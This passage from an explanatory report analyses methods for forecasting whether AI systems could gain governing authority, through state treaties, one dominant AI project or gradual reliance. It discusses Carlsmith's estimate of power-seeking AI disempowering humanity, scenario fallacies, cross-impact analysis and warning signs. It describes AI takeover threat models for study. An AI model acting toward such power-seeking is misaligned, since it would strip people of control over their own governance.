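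The researchers' answers are also logically inconsistent. The group asked about losing control of AI gave twice the median probability of the group asked about AI catastrophe from any cause, which includes loss of control and so must be at least as likely. Each group saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Naming a specific cause evidently made the outcome easier to imagine, as a detailed scenario does for its readers.

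Carlsmith split the risk of AI disempowering nearly everyone into five steps, which shows where people disagree. He gave a 65% chance that building AI that plans and pursues goals at a high level would be possible and affordable by 2070. If so, he gave an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build it, and a 40% chance that aligned versions would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people still wanted to use. He then gave a 65% chance that some of these systems would seek power in harmful ways, and a 40% chance that this would end up disempowering nearly everyone. The product is about 5.4%.

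AI progress since 2021 has made the first two steps look much more likely. But even if both were certain, the probabilities of the remaining three would multiply to 10.4%. Anyone arguing for a much higher or lower figure has to dispute how hard alignment is or how well people would respond, and neither can be judged from gains in AI capability alone.

Forecasting platforms, where anyone can enter a prediction, are better suited to events with a clear result. The Centre for Future Generations used a forecast from one platform, Metaculus, to check its fastest scenario. The median prediction was that by the end of 2025 the best AI would score 1.21 on a test of AI research tasks, on which a strong reference solution scores 1. The test measures only one part of one driver, and an AI that does well on it could still be far from able to settle disputes between states.

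Prediction markets are especially unsuited to forecasting an AI takeover because traders would not expect to collect their winnings after one. Predictions that an AI will hold public office are easier to judge, but the results can still be misread. A forecaster who had predicted that some government would appoint an AI minister by the end of 2025 would have claimed success when Albania presented Diella, but the country's Constitutional Court later found that Diella was not a minister.

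Forecasters would do better to ask directly about AI systems' power to govern. For example, they could estimate the chance that by the end of 2040 a treaty with at least 20 member states will let an AI system issue binding decisions that take effect without a person's approval. Anyone could check the answer by reading the treaty. This question would not cover a case in which a human official signs every decision without reading it, so forecasters could also estimate how often officials change what the AI proposes.

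### How well such methods have worked

Even professional forecasters can judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of the events in it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. At a forecasting conference in 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's probability estimates were roughly three times as high.

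Working through scenarios can also make judgement worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that after he asked specialists to consider detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among experts who were usually the most open-minded, because they could imagine each scenario coming true. Someone who has just read ten AI scenarios should therefore check that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes don't add up to more than 100%.

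Long-range forecasts of world politics are rare, because researchers have to wait decades to score them. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts made up to 25 years earlier. Specialists did better than educated non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Building a bomb takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can follow. A treaty giving authority to AI would also take years of visible negotiation, but a seizure of power or a slow change in how officials work might leave few such signs.

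In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that by 2025 AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on slow progress.

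The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so its results don't show that the people with the highest estimates of catastrophe are right. A forecaster who correctly predicts that an AI will win a mathematics contest may still be wrong about what governments will do with that AI. Wood's scenario was also only partly accurate. He imagined that in 2025 the UN would hold a huge assembly on AI, at which delegates would make fine speeches but agree to nothing that restrained it. He was wrong about the assembly but largely right about how little power governments would give up, since the two bodies that the UN set up instead cannot bind a state.

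## How likely the drivers are to occur together

AI ability is the only one of the five drivers that all three routes to AI authority require. Each of the other four matters to some routes but makes no difference to another, or even hinders it.

### What each route needs

The drivers in this table are AI that keeps improving, growing rivalry over the rules for AI, weakening international institutions, worsening climate damage, and greater willingness among people and governments to accept AI authority.

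| Driver | Agreement between states | Dominance by one AI project | Gradual reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ability | **Required:** the system must do better than human inspectors, in ways both sides can check | **Required:** one project must be far ahead of the rest | **Required:** software must be good and cheap enough for routine work |
| Rivalry over AI rules | **Obstructive:** neither power trusts a system the other built | **Helpful:** a race discourages sharing and caution | **Helpful:** ministries drop slow human review to keep up |
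| Weakening institutions | **Obstructive:** fewer experts can negotiate terms, and a paralysed body cannot delegate | **Irrelevant:** even a strong UN could not stop a project in a country with a veto | **Helpful:** short-staffed bodies turn to software |
| Climate pressure | **Helpful:** states want fast disaster payments, though they still disagree about emissions | **Irrelevant:** it would at most supply a justification | **Helpful:** disasters produce more cases than officials can assess |
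| Consent | **Required:** governments have to sign | **Irrelevant:** a project with a decisive lead needs nobody's permission | **Helpful:** people who trust AI object less, but nobody asks them to decide |

If all five drivers were at full strength, an AI treaty would be hard to negotiate, because two of them obstruct it. A single project could become dominant while the climate was stable and the UN well funded. No particular combination of drivers is therefore necessary for AI to gain authority.

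Some of these entries depend on how strong the driver is. Without rivalry, the United States and China would have no race to stop and less reason to sign a treaty, but intense rivalry makes them unwilling to share an enforcer. Each route also requires a different form of AI ability. If a dozen suppliers sell equally good systems, gradual reliance becomes easier and dominance harder.

### Five conditions at once

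Suppose, for illustration, that a scenario requires five conditions, each with a 50% chance of occurring. If the conditions are independent, meaning that none makes another more or less likely, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

If five conditions each have a 50% chance of holding but may not be independent, the chance that all five hold can be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each condition would hold in 50. The chance of all five is 50% if they hold in the same 50 futures, and zero if any two of them never hold in the same future. A forecaster who has estimated only the separate probabilities therefore knows very little about how likely the whole scenario is.

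Conditions often coincide because they share a cause. Suppose a severe crisis has a probability of 0.3 and would raise the probability of each condition from 0.2 without the crisis to 0.8 with it. Suppose also that the conditions are otherwise independent. Each condition then has an overall probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.38.

The probability of all five drivers occurring together is 0.3 × 0.8⁵ + 0.7 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.099. Almost all of this comes from futures in which the crisis happens. Treating the drivers as independent would give 0.38⁵, or about 0.008, which is about a twelfth of the correct answer.

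The mistake is smaller when a scenario requires fewer conditions.

| Conditions required | Probability if independent | Probability with the crisis as a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
| 2 | 14% | 22% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 9.9% |

Of the five drivers, gradual reliance strictly requires only capable AI, so it could happen without a crisis to bring about the others. The likelihood of a scenario such as Wood's, which combines climate breakdown, rivalry and careless use of AI, depends much more on whether its parts share a cause.

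### What a crisis could do

War, financial collapse and a major AI accident could each change several drivers at once. In a war, governments would automate decisions to act faster, neglect the institutions they share with their enemies, and ask citizens to accept emergency measures. A financial collapse would cut the budgets of treaty bodies and make them rely more on cheap software, but it would also reduce investment in AI. An AI accident that harmed several countries might frighten rivals into accepting monitoring they had refused.

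Crises can also set off other crises. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, tracks twelve long-term stresses, including climate heating. It argues that such stresses make it easier for a trigger event to push global systems into crisis.

A severe enough run of disasters would make AI authority less likely, because AI depends on chips, electricity and trade. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* models economic shocks up to 2075. In its projections, the world recovers within 25 years from even a single deeply catastrophic event, but several catastrophes close together could cause a depression with no visible recovery in that time.

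People might also respond to a disaster by banning AI authority. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on a treaty requiring early notice of such accidents. The next year Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. An AI accident could likewise lead to stricter international rules for AI and national bans on letting it make important decisions, neither of which would give an AI system any authority.

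In the example with five conditions, if half of all crises led to a ban that blocked the scenario, the scenario's probability would fall from 9.9% to 4.9%. Bans would have to follow about 92% of crises to lower it to 0.8%, the probability if the conditions were independent. Bans that frequent seem unlikely after wars or financial collapses, but more plausible after disasters that AI had clearly caused.

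### Cross-impact analysis

Planners use cross-impact analysis for events that influence one another. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) recalls developing it with Olaf Helmer in 1966. They first used it in a game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotional gift. Each card described a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to find out whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events.

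Gordon and a colleague turned the procedure into a computer program in 1968. In the version Gordon describes, experts estimate the probability of each event, and then what that probability would become if any one of the others happened. The program picks an event at random, uses a random number to determine whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the others, and repeats these steps until it has covered every event. After many runs, it counts how often each event occurred. The same runs could show how often several events occurred together.

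The program multiplies odds instead of adding percentages, so no probability can rise above 100%. In one of Gordon's examples, an event has a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. If a second event happens, the chance rises to 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, which multiplies the odds by 4.5. If other events had already raised the chance to 50%, the same multiplier would raise it to 82%.

The method can also reveal estimates that contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI treaty between the United States and China a 50% chance, and worsening rivalry a 60% chance. Out of 100 futures, both must occur in at least 10 and at most 50. If rivalry worsens, the chance of a treaty must therefore be between 17% (10/60) and 83% (50/60). A forecaster who also believes that worsening rivalry would rule out a treaty has to change at least one of these three estimates.

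Collecting the estimates is tedious when there are many events. Ten events require 90 conditional judgements and 40 require 1,560, though the five drivers would need only 20. The method also considers events only in pairs, while some important effects involve three or more. For example, staff cuts may lead a treaty body to delegate work to AI only if the software is good and the members still want the work done. Gordon also acknowledges that nobody has proved the premise that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional ones.

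*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends cross-impact analysis for especially important decisions, but found no empirical studies of its accuracy. It warns that the usual simulations concentrate on the most likely scenarios and may neglect extreme ones. It describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that used the method to produce four groups of AI futures. In one group, power passes from states to leading AI companies, but none of the four descriptions includes an AI system that governs.

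AI can now supply the judgements about how each factor would affect the others. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), five simulated experts debated Germany's energy transition and scored these effects. Simulated panels make large studies much easier to run. But if all five experts ran on the same language model, they would tend to share its mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence.

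### A model of the world in 2040

The study closest to addressing how these drivers combine is *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), which uses a method called cross-impact balance analysis. It covers 11 global systems, including world order, climate, conflict and information technology. Each system can be in one of three to five states in 2040, which allows 4.05 million combinations. The researchers made more than 1,800 judgements, on a scale from −3 to 3, about how strongly a state of one system would promote or inhibit a state of another.

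A combination is consistent if each system is in the state with the highest total score, given the states of all the others. Suppose staff cuts add 2 to the score for an AI administrator and intense rivalry subtracts 3, while for human administrators staff cuts subtract 2 and rivalry adds 3. The AI administrator's total is −1 and the human administrators' is +1, so a scenario that combined staff cuts, intense rivalry and an AI administrator would be inconsistent.

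Only 11 of the 4.05 million combinations were consistent. Six had a fragmented world order, four had consolidated blocs, and one had a rules-based multilateral order. None had "thick global governance" (the model's term). All 11 had warming of at least 2.5°C by 2100, including the one good future, so climate pressure did little to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

Software then adjusted the inconsistent combinations step by step to see where they would settle. About 3.6 million combinations led to one of the 11 consistent futures. Of these combinations, 75% ended in a world that was fragmented or divided into blocs and had an "unmanaged rollout" of information technology. Only 0.3% ended in the rules-based order.

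Gradual reliance on AI fits a divided world with unmanaged technology better than a worldwide treaty does. But the model includes no state in which AI holds authority, so it offers only indirect evidence about the routes.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues overstate their findings when they call the consistent combinations the world's most probable futures. Counting combinations gives an absurd starting point the same weight as a realistic one, and the scores are their own judgements. They acknowledge that their values influence those judgements, and plan to publish the scores so that others can change them.

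*From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) extends the method to include sudden shocks and uncertainty about the scores. Ross stresses that the frequencies from such runs are not probabilities and warns against treating the results as ready for use in policy.

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using cross‐impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, argue that versions of cross-impact analysis without probabilities are a poor basis for assessing risk, because a cautious estimate should never be lower than the true risk. They instead turn experts' statements into limits on the probabilities and calculate the lowest and highest overall risk that fit those limits. For AI authority the range might be very wide, but it would show how much the experts had left undecided.

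### Two opposite errors

The conjunction fallacy makes detailed scenarios seem too likely, as Tversky and Kahneman found when they tested analysts in 1982. People make the error less often when they estimate counts instead of percentages. In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. The second group cannot be larger than the first, but 65% of students gave it a higher figure. When the researchers asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% of students made this error. A reader of AI 2027 could similarly ask in how many of 100 futures rival AI systems negotiate a treaty, and in how many of those they also design its enforcer.

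The opposite error is to divide an event into so many stages that it seems almost impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

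Yudkowsky says estimates that multiply the probabilities of several stages usually go wrong in three ways. People don't account for how much they would have learned by the time the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also avoid assigning very high probabilities, so each extra stage pushes the answer closer to zero. Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%, while six at 90% give 53%.

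Giving a 50% chance each to talks, inspections, a shared AI system, automatic penalties, ratification and compliance, and then multiplying them, would make an AI treaty look too unlikely. Two governments that had already let a shared system inspect their data centres would trust each other far more than they do now, so the later stages should be given higher probabilities. The governments might also skip a stage, for instance by adopting the system provisionally in an emergency.

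Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors could revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that each figure already assumed the earlier steps had succeeded, and that there was no significant alternative path to include. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row. He still considered the method a good one, partly because businesses use it fairly successfully to predict how many potential customers will eventually buy something.

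Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that calling the method a "fallacy" confuses it with mistakes in using it. One quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest, who said its top forecasters used the method all the time. These replies are persuasive. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is sound if each probability takes account of the earlier stages, and Yudkowsky's three warnings are useful checks on whether it does.

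Adding up the chances of a long list of overlapping routes can make almost any outcome look likely, a mistake that *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If three routes each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 30% only if no two can happen together. It is about 27% if they are independent, and 10% if they all happen in the same futures.

A fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how a system might fail, helps to avoid both mistakes. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees to show how a superintelligence might seize control. A fault tree joins conditions that must all hold with an "and", and alternative routes with an "or". In a fault tree for AI authority, capable AI would appear as a condition under all three routes, so a forecaster could see that the routes are not independent.

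### Signs to watch for

When starting estimates are this uncertain, it helps to decide in advance which events would change them. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* suggests treating repeated matches between events and a scenario as a warning. A match is stronger evidence if it was unlikely to happen anyway. For example, a sign that is three times as likely if a route is under way as if it is not would raise a 10% estimate to 25%. Even an alarming sign should not change the estimate if it is equally likely in both cases.

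The RAND research organisation's report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) proposes two triggers for reconsidering any plan that assumes slow progress in AI ability. One is AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and the other is the automation of more than half of AI research.

AI may soon reach the software threshold. At METR's latest rate of doubling, the time horizon of public models would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about six months, though the models would complete tasks of that length only half the time. Reaching either threshold would raise the estimates for all three routes, so telling the routes apart requires other signs.

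| Route | Signs that would raise the estimate | Signs that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between states | The United States and China test the same monitoring software in each other's data centres; a treaty lets an AI finding trigger a penalty without a person's approval | Either government bans foreign monitoring software from its data centres; new treaties require people to decide every case |
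| Dominance by one AI project | The leader's advantage grows over several generations of models; a government seizes or merges the leading companies | Rivals keep matching the best models within months; other countries keep control of chips or equipment the leader needs |
| Gradual reliance | Officials change fewer AI recommendations as caseloads grow; treaty bodies close the units that could work without AI | Treaty bodies pass regular tests of working without AI; one of them goes back to human decisions after an error |

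Signs of agreement are the easiest to observe, because governments usually have to publish treaties and persuade parliaments to approve them. Dominance is much harder to detect in advance, since outsiders can compare only the models that companies release or describe. Dominance could also happen quickly. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and they want AI companies to track how much AI is speeding up their own research.

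Officials who rarely change an AI system's recommendations may have gradually come to rely on it and stopped checking them, or the recommendations may be good. An auditor could find out which by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. If officials caught 18 of 20 planted errors one year and only 6 of 20 the next, they would have become much more dependent on the system, even if it had made no mistakes of its own.
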